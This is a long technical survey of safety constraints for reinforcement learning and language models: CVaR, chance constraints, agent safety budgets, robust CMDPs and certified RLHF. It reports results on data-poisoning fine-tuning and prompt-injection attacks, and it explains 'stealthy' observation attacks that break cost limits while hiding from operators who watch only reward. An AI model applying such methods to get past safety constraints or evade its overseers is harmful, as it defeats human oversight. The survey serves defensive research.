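| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.553 | 0.786 | 0.910 | 0.776 |

In all three cases, harm stayed close to the reference level. On Qwen-3.5-4B, it rose only from 0.311 with 5% poisoned data to 0.340 with 50%, while harm without a defence rose from 0.425 to 0.546. The chance constraint had a small lead over the other defences that started from the same reference policy. SafeLoRA, which edits the weight changes after fine-tuning, had a harm score of 0.363 and nearly the same task accuracy. Antibody, which also changes the safety training before fine-tuning, had a lower harm score of 0.273, but its task accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 95.7% for the chance constraint.

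The Llama result shows the weakness of any relative constraint. Safety training had raised this model's harm score from 0.553 to 0.786, and the constraint then preserved the worse model.

The constraint also didn't always preserve the safety of a safer reference model. When fine-tuning started from the version of Qwen-3.5-4B produced by Antibody's safety training, the harm score rose from 0.204 to 0.378 on the same task. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that their measure of degradation didn't capture all of this model's extra safety, and that the threshold, tuned for a different reference, was probably too loose. The constraint protects particular written responses. Any one 100-token response normally has a tiny probability, so a model could keep the probabilities of all the protected responses unchanged and still move most of the remaining probability to harmful answers. The network's tendency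 to treat similar responses alike makes this less likely in practice, but the constraint doesn't rule it out.

The stated share α also had little effect on measured harm. In single runs with α set to 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the harm scores were 0.313, 0.320, 0.300 and 0.314. Entesari and Fazlyab regard this as robustness, but it also means a developer can't set the level of harm by choosing α.

The constraint helped with most of the riskier prompts, but much less with the worst. At the 90th percentile of the 700 prompts, the classifier's harm probability was 0.726 with the constraint and 0.890 without a defence. At the 99th percentile, it was 0.947 with the constraint and 0.992 without, and for the worst prompt, 0.990 and 1.000. This is compatible with a chance constraint, which doesn't limit how bad the tolerated cases can be.

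### The mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst cases are. For a cost Z and a share α, CVaR_α(Z) is the mean cost over the worst share α of cases. A standard formula calculates it without sorting the cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[ max(Z − t, 0) ] / α }.

The best t is the cost at which the worst share begins. For the new assistant from the previous section, let Z be the failure probability of a random prompt and let α be 5%. Setting t to 0.1%, the failure rate on ordinary prompts, gives 0.1% + (1% × 18.9%) / 5% = 3.88%, the same as before.

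CVaR also has a second form, which explains what it protects against. Give every case a weight w between 0 and 1/α, with a mean weight of 1. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = max over such weights of E[ wZ ].

The weighted mean is largest when the worst cases get the highest permitted weight, 1/α. Once a share α of the cases has that weight, the weights already average 1 across all cases, so the rest get zero and the weighted mean equals the plain mean of the worst share α, which is CVaR_α. A limit of d on CVaR_α therefore keeps expected risk at or below d under every new mix of prompts in which no prompt becomes more than 1/α times as common. With α = 5%, this covers a twentyfold increase, but an attacker who repeats one prompt can easily exceed that.

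The next table applies several measures to the two versions of the assistant.

| Measure | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.298% | 0.289% |
| Share of prompts with a failure probability above 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts | 2.16% | 3.88% |
| CVaR over the worst 1% of prompts | 10% | 19% |

If the new policy must do no worse than the reference, it passes when judged by either of the first two measures and fails when judged by either CVaR.

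CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint with the same threshold and share. If the worst 5% of cases have a mean of at most τ, then no more than 5% of cases can exceed τ. The ramp of Entesari and Fazlyab in fact limits CVaR too. Writing t for τ − 1/k, the condition on the ramp's mean rearranges to

t + E[ max(Δ − t, 0) ] / α ≤ τ.

The left side is the expression in the CVaR formula for one particular t, so it can't be smaller than CVaR. A model that meets the condition therefore has a mean degradation of at most 0.1 over the worst 5% of its safety examples, which limits the severity of failures as well as their frequency.

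Whether a CVaR limit adds anything to a limit on expected risk depends on what counts as a case. If each case is one response with a cost of 0 or 1, and failures are rarer than α, CVaR is the expected risk divided by α, so limiting one is the same as limiting the other. To get a different constraint from CVaR, a developer needs either costs that reflect severity or an estimate of each prompt's failure probability.

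### Risk measures at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, train language models with a method called RSA, which applies a risk measure such as CVaR at each token to the value of what may follow. It doesn't limit the CVaR of a whole response's cost. They also test entropic risk, (1/k) ln E[exp(kZ)], in which the exponential gives large values extra weight.

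Applying CVaR at every step, called nested CVaR, is much more cautious than applying it once to the final outcome. Suppose a response is harmful only if two independent choices both go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. The expected risk is 1%, and the CVaR of the final outcome at α = 10% is 10%. Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the last choice. After a wrong first choice, the worst 10% of continuations are all harmful, so the value is 100%. A wrong first choice is itself the worst 10% of first choices, so the nested CVaR of the whole response is also 100%. Each step can multiply the weight of a bad path by 1/α, so over a response of several hundred tokens almost any possible harm can dominate. The advantage of nested CVaR is that it can be computed with a step-by-step recursion like the one for ordinary cost values, whereas a CVaR limit on the total cost generally requires a policy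 that keeps track of the costs so far.

The loss function that RSA trains on is further from a limit on harm. RSA first trains a model for helpfulness, and then trains it on pairs of responses that people ranked by harmlessness. The second stage resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. RSA adds a term based on

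Σ_t Φ( ln( π_r(z | s_t) / π(z | s_t) ) ),

where π_r is the model trained for helpfulness, π is the new model, z is a possible next token and Φ is the risk measure. If Φ were the ordinary mean, each term would be the KL divergence between the two models at that token. The risk measure therefore acts on unusually large changes in token probabilities, while the information about harm comes from the rankings. Rare but severe harm affects the loss only if the ranked pairs contain examples of it.

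The practical version also does not use the adjustable multiplier. It trains one model for helpfulness and another with a large fixed penalty for harm, then averages their weights in a chosen ratio. A developer has to measure the averaged model's risk separately, as with any averaged network.

Zhang and colleagues tested RSA on a 7-billion-parameter model with 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to score the responses. RSA's safety scores were competitive with those of Safe RLHF and SACPO and varied less, which fits the aim of avoiding extreme failures. But the worst 5% of 83 prompts is about four, too few to measure a tail.

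A further test, R-Judge, measures how well a model recognises unsafe behaviour in 569 recorded interactions. Under injection attacks, the version of RSA with CVaR recognised 81% of the unsafe interactions and correctly passed 49% of the safe ones. The figures were 83% and 23% for SACPO, and 64% and 40% for the original model. RSA's better balance is an improvement, but R-Judge does not measure how often a model behaves unsafely itself.

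### Tail risk in multi-step agents

An agent that uses tools can do harm through a sequence of actions, so its risk depends on what it has already done. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, limit this risk while the agent runs, without changing the underlying model. Their system, TAS, gives the whole task one safety budget and deducts the cost of each step. This cost comes partly from rules about tools, arguments and private data, and partly from a language model's assessment.

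Before each action, TAS proceeds as follows:

1. It samples several possible outputs of the proposed action and scores the cost of each.
2. It sorts the costs and takes a weighted average of the highest ones, with the largest weights on the worst. This is a spectral risk measure, a version of CVaR with unequal weights.
3. If the result is below the remaining budget, the agent continues. If it equals the remaining budget, the agent takes the step and then stops.
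4. If the result is above the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action and asks for another. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, it returns a safe default response.

The shared budget makes later decisions depend on earlier ones. With a budget of 20, a step with an estimated tail cost of 8 is acceptable at the start but not after the agent has used 15. If each step had its own limit instead, the amount already used would not affect whether the step is acceptable.

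Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four language models on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks. On average, it lowered the success rate of prompt injections in the user's own request from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of injections hidden in other material from 48.6% to 29.7%. Performance without an attack stayed about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8%.

It is harder to judge how much the tail measure contributes. When an ordinary average replaced it, direct attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. But this change also loosened the limit, because the budget stayed the same and the average of a set of costs is never higher than the average of its worst part. A fair comparison would lower the budget for the version with the average. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget entirely, the success rate was 85.5%, well above the undefended agent's,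 so something else in the system must also affect these figures.

TAS can miss rare failures because it estimates cost from samples. With 20 samples and a cutoff at the 95th percentile, it averages only the two highest costs. If an action has a 1% chance of a disastrous output, there is an 82% chance that none of the samples shows it. The actual cost of a step can therefore exceed both the estimate and the remaining budget.

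### A budget that no run may exceed

The strictest of these constraints applies to every run:

Pr( Σ_t c_t ≤ d ) = 1.

A policy can only meet such an almost-sure limit efficiently if it knows how much of the budget is left. The usual method adds this number to the state. It starts at b_0 = d and changes by

b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t.

The policy can then choose different actions in the same situation, depending on the remaining budget b. Training subtracts a large penalty from the reward whenever b falls below zero. In the toy problem of Jiang and colleagues, the limit is 4, so the routes with a cost of 5 leave a budget of −1. Any penalty above 5 lowers their reward from 8 to below the third route's reward of 3, which makes the best policy safe in every run.

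InferenceGuard (2025) tracks the remaining safety budget in this way while a language model generates a response. A simple version would propose several continuations, estimate how much each would add to the cost, and discard those that would exceed the budget. If a refusal with a cost of zero is always available, the system can use it whenever no continuation fits. The limit then holds for every response, regardless of which prompts users send.

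The guarantee from an almost-sure limit also depends on three assumptions. A safe way to continue must exist from every point the system can reach. The system must detect in time that a harmless-looking beginning leads to a high-cost ending, which requires an accurate cost critic or a check of the finished response before anyone sees it. And the cost model must be accurate, since the limit applies to its scores. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about one test response in seven. An almost-sure limit on such a model's scores would still let through harmful responses that the model scores as safe, and an attacker would look for those.

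Generation also becomes slower. A system that writes a response in ten parts and considers eight continuations for each generates eight times as much text and must score 80 candidates.

### What the stricter constraints cost

The toy problem shows how much each constraint lowers the reward when everything is known exactly. If a policy takes one of the high-cost routes in a fraction p of runs, its mean reward is 3 + 5p. The constraints differ in how large they allow p to be.

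| Constraint, with a limit of 4 | Largest share of runs that cost 5 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of at most 4 | 50% | 5.5 |
| At most 10% of runs cost more than 4 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Mean of at most 4 over the worst 10% of runs | 5% | 3.25 |
| No run costs more than 4 | 0% | 3 |

Real training doesn't always follow this pattern. RePO has a stricter aim than Safe RLHF but produced more helpful models, which suggests that the training method can matter more than the performance a constraint loses in theory. A constraint clearly lowered accuracy when Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with half of the data poisoned. The constrained model solved 26.7% of the test problems, compared with 63.3% for the undefended one, but its harm score was 0.360 instead of 0.637. Two other defences kept harm equally low, but their models solved only about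 14% of the problems. On the easier SST-2 task, the constraint lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Stricter constraints also make less use of each sample. In RePO, only unsafe responses provide information about cost, and at the assistant's risk of 0.298%, a batch of 1,000 responses contains about three unsafe ones. The chance constraint needs a second gradient, which doubled the time per training step. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a Lagrange multiplier version that avoids most of this extra time. It did about as well on SST-2, but its harm score on GSM8K was 0.380, compared with 0.303 for the full method in the same test.

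Estimating CVaR over the worst 1% of prompts uses only 100 prompts from a test of 10,000, and the developer has to find them first. Suppose the reference assistant answers each prompt ten times. About 200 of the ordinary prompts will show at least one failure by chance, while about 35 of the 100 rare prompts will show none. Picking the prompts with the highest observed failure rates therefore mixes the two kinds and favours prompts that happened to fail more often than their true rate. The estimated CVaR would be about 14%, although the true value is 10%. More responses per prompt reduce this error, but for the same total number of responses the test then covers fewer prompts and is more likely to miss a rare kind altogether.

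## What happens when observations or the environment are attacked?

Most of the constraints in the previous section limit failures across cases that arise by chance, but an attacker can choose them. In control tasks such as driving or robot locomotion, researchers can define exactly what the attacker can do, so they can prove guarantees or show that none exist. The attacker may falsify what the policy observes, change how the environment responds to actions, or change the rewards and costs from one run to the next.

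### False observations

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who corrupts the policy's observations but not the true state. In state s, the attacker shows the policy a false observation ν(s). The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment applies that action to s. The same model covers ordinary sensor errors, which can't do more harm than the worst attack of the same size.

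The false observation has to lie in the perturbation set

B(s) = { s′ : ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε },

a ball of radius ε around the true observation. In the experiments, this means that no single number in the observation may change by more than ε, which is 0.05 for simulated cars and 0.025 for drones and four-legged "ants".

### Why the best constrained policies are vulnerable

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit d, because no policy within the limit can earn more reward than the best feasible one.

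If tempting policies exist, the best feasible policy has an expected cost of exactly d. If its expected cost were lower, it could follow a tempting policy in a small, randomly chosen share of runs and earn more reward while staying within the limit, so it wouldn't be the best. In the three-route problem from earlier sections, for example, the best policy has a mean cost of exactly 4. A policy at the limit has no safety margin, so any attack that raises its expected cost breaks the limit.

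An attacker can break the limit even by trying to increase the reward. If the attacked policy earns more than the best feasible policy, it behaves like a tempting policy, so its cost must be above d. In one test task, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost above a certain speed, so false observations that make it run faster can raise both reward and cost. Liu and colleagues call such an attack stealthy because an operator who watches only for a drop in reward won't notice it.

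They test this maximum-reward attack and a maximum-cost attack. The latter chooses

ν(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximises E[ Q_C(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s̃),

where Q_C(s, a) is a critic's estimate of the expected future cost after action a in the true state s. The attacker finds s̃ by following the gradient through the critic and the policy, which requires access to both networks. The maximum-reward attack replaces Q_C with the critic for reward.

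Smooth policies limit the damage. Suppose that moving the observation by a distance x changes the action probabilities by at most Lx in total variation. If the attacker falsifies one observation, the cost value rises by at most

2Lε ( p_s C_max + γC_max / (1 − γ) ),

where C_max is the highest cost of a step and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. A policy is therefore harder to attack if it reacts smoothly and stays away from unsafe states. The corresponding bound for attacks throughout a run is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and C_max = 1, it allows an excess of more than 20,000, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100.

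### Training under attack

To make policies more robust, Liu and colleagues train them on attacked observations. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts while the attacker falsifies its observations.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier using the rewards and costs of these runs.
3. The attacker's critics learn from the new data, and ε grows gradually towards its final value. A strong attack at the start could prevent the policy from exploring.

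The table compares ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with training against the maximum-cost attack. In the Run tasks, robots have to run fast without crossing either of two boundaries or exceeding a speed threshold. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. Each figure is the mean over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

| Task | Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
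|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | Ordinary | 560.9 | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Car-Run | Adversarial | 505.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | Ordinary | 346.1 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Drone-Run | Adversarial | 263.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | Ordinary | 703.1 | 1.3 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Ant-Run | Adversarial | 615.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | Ordinary | 446.8 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Car-Circle | Adversarial | 270.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
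| Drone-Circle | Ordinary | 706.9 | 4.6 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Drone-Circle | Adversarial | 309.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | Ordinary | 186.7 | 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.6 |
| Ant-Circle | Adversarial | 121.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Policies that looked safe without an attack became very unsafe under one. Adversarial training prevented most of the additional cost, but it reduced the reward earned without an attack by 10% to 56%.

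The maximum-reward attack was stealthy in four of the six tasks. In Car-Run, for example, it increased the ordinary policy's reward from 561 to 625. In Drone-Circle, however, it cut the reward from 707 to 122, which an operator would notice.

Methods designed for ordinary reinforcement learning transferred poorly to the constrained setting. An older attack that changes the policy's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but often failed to raise the cost, probably because a robot that moves badly doesn't get near the danger. Training on random noise gave no protection in Car-Run, where the cost under the maximum-cost attack was still 183.8. A method that penalises changes in the action probabilities raised the cost in Car-Circle to 126.3.

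In theory, a policy that meets the limit against the maximum-cost attacker meets it against every attacker restricted to the same perturbation set, because no other attack in that set can cause a higher cost. The implemented attacker only approximates this maximum. The maximum-reward attack caused clearly higher costs for the adversarially trained policies in five of the six tasks, which would be impossible if the maximum-cost attacker were exact. One possible reason is that the attacker picks each false observation using a critic that estimates the policy's cost without further attacks. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack were more robust, with a mean cost of at most 6.8 under either attack, but this test result is not a guarantee.

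### Perturbations linked over time

An attacker can also coordinate the false observations over several steps, for example by increasing a position error slowly until the robot drifts out of the safe region. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train policies against such time-linked perturbations. Their method trains a worst-case cost critic instead of a separate attacker. After a step with cost c that leads to state s′, the critic's target is

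c + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ that an attacker could provoke by perturbing the observation in s′. (The printed training loss has a minimum here, presumably by mistake, since that would estimate the best case.)

The method also puts two limits on the rewards the policy receives under attack. Rewards at different times must not be too strongly correlated, and the entropy of recent rewards, a measure of how spread out they are, must not change too quickly. These limits are meant to stop an attacker from learning to predict the reward.

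Xu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a rolling ball, using a time-linked attacker that they designed themselves.

| Training | Reward under attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian | 630.7 | 75.4 |
| Random noise | 600.3 | 72.8 |
| Maximum-cost attack (Liu and colleagues) | 521.6 | 25.3 |
| TCRL | 709.4 | 3.8 |

The reduction in cost is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the critic and how much from the limits on rewards. Those limits may help little against an attacker who has the policy's weights and doesn't need to learn from rewards.

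An attacker that links perturbations over time can't cause a higher expected cost than the theoretical maximum-cost attacker. When the policy is fixed, choosing false observations is a Markov decision process, so remembering earlier steps gives the attacker no advantage. If both attackers had the same ε, the cost of 25.3 is further evidence that Liu and colleagues' training attack doesn't reach the true maximum.

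### Changes to the dynamics

An attacker, or simply bad weather, can also change how the environment responds to actions. Let J_C(π, P) be the policy's expected cost when the transition probabilities are P, and let U be the set of environments that the developer wants to cover. The robust constraint is

max over P in U of J_C(π, P) ≤ d.

A robust CMDP usually treats reward the same way, maximising the lowest expected reward over U. When U contains only one environment, this is an ordinary CMDP.

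The environment with the lowest reward may differ from the one with the highest cost. Suppose a delivery drone earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 1 in a headwind, and a reward of 8 at a cost of 5 in a tailwind. The robust problem uses the lowest reward, 4, and the highest cost, 5. With λ = 1, the combined score r − λc is 4 − 5 = −1. But the score is 3 in either wind, so no single environment gives the robust problem's value.

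The usual Lagrangian method therefore no longer reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The proof that there is no duality gap also fails, because it relies on finding a policy whose state-action frequencies are the average of two other policies' frequencies. In a robust CMDP, a policy has different frequencies in each environment, and a policy that matches the average in one generally doesn't match it in another. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) states that strong duality, the absence of a gap, does not hold for robust CMDPs.

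Even without a gap, training can get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two environments and two actions. If a policy always takes the second action, shifting it slightly towards the first improves the objective in one environment and worsens the constraint cost in the other. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although always taking the first action would be better. In a slightly modified version, the policy is a strict local optimum. With γ = 0.9, examples of this kind can leave a gap of at least 1.7 in the Lagrangian, on a scale where the total discounted cost is at most 10.

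### The epigraph reformulation

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues avoid adding the two gradients by turning the reward into a second constraint. In terms of reward, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a target reward b.
2. Search for the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers, the shortfall b − min_P J_R(π, P) and the excess cost max_P J_C(π, P) − d.
3. If the result is at most 0, some policy reaches the target within the limit, so raise b. Otherwise lower b. Halve the range of possible targets each time.

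Each update in the second step follows only the gradient of the larger number, so the two gradients can't cancel. If the total reward lies between 0 and 10, ten halvings narrow the range containing the best target to about 0.01.

The paper originally claimed that this method always finds a near-optimal policy, but according to an erratum, the main result is incorrect. The error was in the proof that the second step has no bad local optima. The reformulation is still valid, and so is the search over b if the second step succeeds.

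*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample without any constraint, using three states, two actions and two possible environments. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, compared with 0.505 for always taking the second. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so training with small steps never moves far from it.

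They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if U is rectangular, meaning that the attacker can choose the transitions for each state and action separately. Rectangular sets normally make robust problems easy because the worst transitions can be calculated one state at a time. The constraint prevents this because the maximum in the second step is taken over reward and cost once for the whole run. Training works under extra conditions, for example if every policy has a unique worst environment.

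The epigraph method may still be useful in practice. In the original experiments, which used small random environments with five constraints, it quickly found feasible policies with good objective values in every setting, while the Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in some settings. A developer would have to check the policy's worst-case cost separately.

### Later methods for robust CMDPs

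Other researchers have tried to avoid the search over b, which requires a full training run for each target. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) solves a single problem that concentrates on the constraints while the policy violates one. Its method was at least twice as fast as the epigraph method with γ = 0.9 and at least three times as fast with γ = 0.995. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also avoids the Lagrangian argument, and it proves that the final policy's violation stays within a chosen tolerance. Given the hardness result, no efficient algorithm can guarantee this for all robust CMDPs unless P = NP, so such guarantees must depend on assumptions that rule out the hard cases.

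Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the Lagrangian and train the policy against an environment model optimised to minimise it. They report significant improvements in robustness tests. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* extends robust constraints to the long-run average cost per step, which suits systems that run continuously. It also notes that bisection searches can fail when estimates of worst-case values are noisy.

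### Constraints that an opponent can change

The problem is even harder when an opponent can change the costs from one round to the next. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) study a repeated game in which a player wants a high average reward but must keep the long-run average cost at or below a limit. The natural benchmark is the reward in hindsight, which is the highest average reward the player could have earned with one fixed strategy that met the limit, had the player known how often the opponent would make each choice.

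They show that no player can always match this benchmark, using a game with a cost limit of 0:

| Player's choice | Opponent chooses left | Opponent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Bottom | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The opponent starts by choosing right. If this continues forever, the player can choose top at most half the time without exceeding the limit, so the player must sometimes choose bottom. As soon as the share of top falls to three quarters, the opponent switches to left for an equal number of rounds and then starts again.

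Suppose the first phase lasts 1,000 rounds, and the player chooses top 750 times and bottom 250 times. The player has earned 750 − 250 = 500 and can earn at most 1,000 in the next 1,000 rounds, so the average over all 2,000 rounds is at most 0.75. In hindsight, the opponent chose each side half of the time, so always choosing top would have met the limit and earned an average of 1. Mannor and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps returning to 7/8 or less at moments when the benchmark is 1, however long the game lasts.

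The player can always match a lower benchmark, the closed convex hull of the reward in hindsight. In this game it is 1 − q, where q is the share of rounds in which the opponent chooses right. At q = 1/2, the player can therefore guarantee a long-run reward of only 0.5, not 1.

The impossibility depends on the opponent's influence over the cost. If the opponent can change only the rewards, the strategies that meet the limit stay the same, so the reward in hindsight is the maximum of several linear functions of q. This maximum is convex, so it equals its convex hull and the player can match it.

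### Changing losses with stable constraints

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies this more favourable case for tasks with many steps. An adversary may change the losses (negative rewards) arbitrarily between episodes. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and the costs in each episode are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The learner's past observations about safety therefore remain relevant.

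In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) argue that a good episode shouldn't offset a bad one, since avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. The expected cost therefore has to stay within the limit in every episode. To meet the limit from the first episode, the learner starts from a baseline policy whose known cost c_0 is strictly below it, as in the online methods described earlier.

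Zuo and Stradi measure performance by regret, which is the learner's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed feasible policy in hindsight. With high probability, their algorithm meets the limit in every episode and has a regret of at most

Õ( √T / ρ + 1 / (mρ) ).

- T is the number of episodes.
- m is the baseline's safety margin, d − c_0. (The paper itself uses the letter d for this margin.)
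- ρ is the largest safety margin that any policy could achieve, so it is at least m. The learner doesn't know it in advance.
- Õ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The short form above also leaves out the number of states and actions and the length of an episode.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. With T = 1,000,000, m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. Using the original baseline throughout gives a leading term of √T / m, or 100,000.

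The improvement comes from finding a better baseline first. The algorithm looks for a policy that might have a large margin and calculates a pessimistic bound on its cost. It mixes this policy with the original baseline so that the expected cost stays within the limit, and continues until it has a policy whose margin is at least ρ/2. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the baseline's cost is 0.29 and an unknown policy could cost up to 1. The learner can then try the unknown policy in 1.4% of episodes. With a new baseline that costs 0.25, this rises to 6.7%.

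Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve the regret's dependence on T, m and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. However, the bound is less informative about actual performance. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, its first term has an additional factor of H²S√A and its second has one of H²S³A. For a task with 10 steps per episode, 100 states, 5 actions and the same margins, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the learner has completed more than 50 billion episodes, even without the omitted constants and logarithms.

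### What a robust guarantee covers

A robust guarantee covers only the perturbations in the stated set. A policy that is safe for every observation error up to 0.05 may fail at 0.06. It may also fail with perfect observations if the floor is slippery. Even within the stated set, the guarantee usually limits only the expected cost.

If the developer builds U from data, as in the pessimistic estimates discussed earlier, the guarantee also depends on whether U contains the true environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes, as an exercise, the result that if U contains the true environment with a given probability, the optimal robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value there with at least that probability.

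That probability applies only if the environment stays as it was when the developer collected the data. The robot from the section on environment models has a violation probability of 0.01 per step. If U allows any probability up to 0.012, the robot's worst-case cost value is about 0.55, which meets a robust limit of 0.56. If someone then wets the floor and the probability rises to 0.02, the cost value is about 0.67 and the robot exceeds the limit, even though the proof was correct. A larger U could have covered the wet floor, but the robot might then have had to move more cautiously on dry floors too.

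## How far do safety constraints hold against adversarial prompts?

In the robotics experiments of the previous section, a false observation had to stay within a fixed distance of the true one. Attacks on a language model have no such boundary, because there is no true prompt to measure from and the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. For example, adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a translation can preserve its meaning even though every word changes.

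A developer could consider only a bounded set of prompts, such as all those of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that set contains about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, too many to test each one and find the prompt with the highest failure probability. A smaller set makes a proof possible but leaves out more attacks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SmoothLLM, a defence with certified robustness to altered prompts. Its guarantee covers variations in the input text, but not in the intent behind it.

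The attacker also moves last. The developer fixes the policy, and the attacker then looks for a prompt that works against it. The safety requirement is therefore

max over x in X of risk(π at x) ≤ d,

where X is the set of prompts the attacker can send. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Testing a policy on known jailbreaks can show that it fails this requirement, but not that it meets it. A policy that refuses every request meets it for any X, so the practical question is how robust a model can become while remaining useful.

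### The penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF

CS-RLHF, a method from Pandit and colleagues, changes Safe RLHF's cost model and multiplier. The new cost model learns only from labels of "safe" and "unsafe", and gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF, which also learns from rankings, can score a safe response as unsafe just because another response is even safer. In their example, this happens with about five responses per prompt. But the example includes only comparisons that raise the score, and with two responses per prompt, as in Safe RLHF, the same formula gives a score of about −1, which is safe.

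Pandit and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a direct test. They trained their own cost model on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with the original on 1,000 test responses. The original labelled 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, while the new model mislabelled only 22. The original correctly labelled all 534 unsafe responses, and the new model mislabelled eight. The original's accuracy was therefore 58%, although Dai and colleagues reported at least 84.5%. The two groups may have used different test responses or a different boundary between safe and unsafe scores.

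CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight λ. The policy maximises

J_R(π) − λ max( J_C(π) − d, 0 ),

so it pays a penalty only when its mean cost is above the limit. The maximum applies after the averaging, whereas Rectified Policy Optimization applies it to each response first. Suppose the limit is 0.5, half of the responses have a cost of 0.1 and the other half have a cost of 0.9. The mean cost is 0.5, so CS-RLHF applies no penalty. The mean of max(c − 0.5, 0) is 0.2, so a penalty on each response would still push the policy to improve.

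Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample, which means low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones. Yet they criticise Lagrangian methods for guaranteeing safety only on average, and argue that jailbreaks make guarantees for each instance essential.

### What the theorem proves

Let R_max be the largest absolute reward. By the theorem, a policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, and its mean cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε.

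The proof compares a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε with the best feasible policy. The first scores less than R_max − λε, which is at most 0. The second incurs no penalty, so its score is its expected reward, which the proof assumes isn't negative. But the theorem allows negative rewards. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the proof requires λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. With the λ of 20 that Pandit and colleagues used and rewards between −10 and 10, the corrected bound allows a policy to exceed the limit by as much as 1, which rules out nothing because costs lie between 0 and 1.

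The fixed penalty does have the advantage of avoiding the jumps between routes that a Lagrange multiplier causes. In the three-route toy problem, let p be the share of runs that take a high-cost route. With λ = 3, the penalised score is 3 + 5p up to p = 0.5 and 6 − p above that. The best policy therefore has p = 0.5 and a mean cost of exactly 4, but half of the runs still cost 5.

The theorem bounds only the mean cost over the training prompts, so it doesn't bound the risk on jailbreaks that were rare or absent in training.

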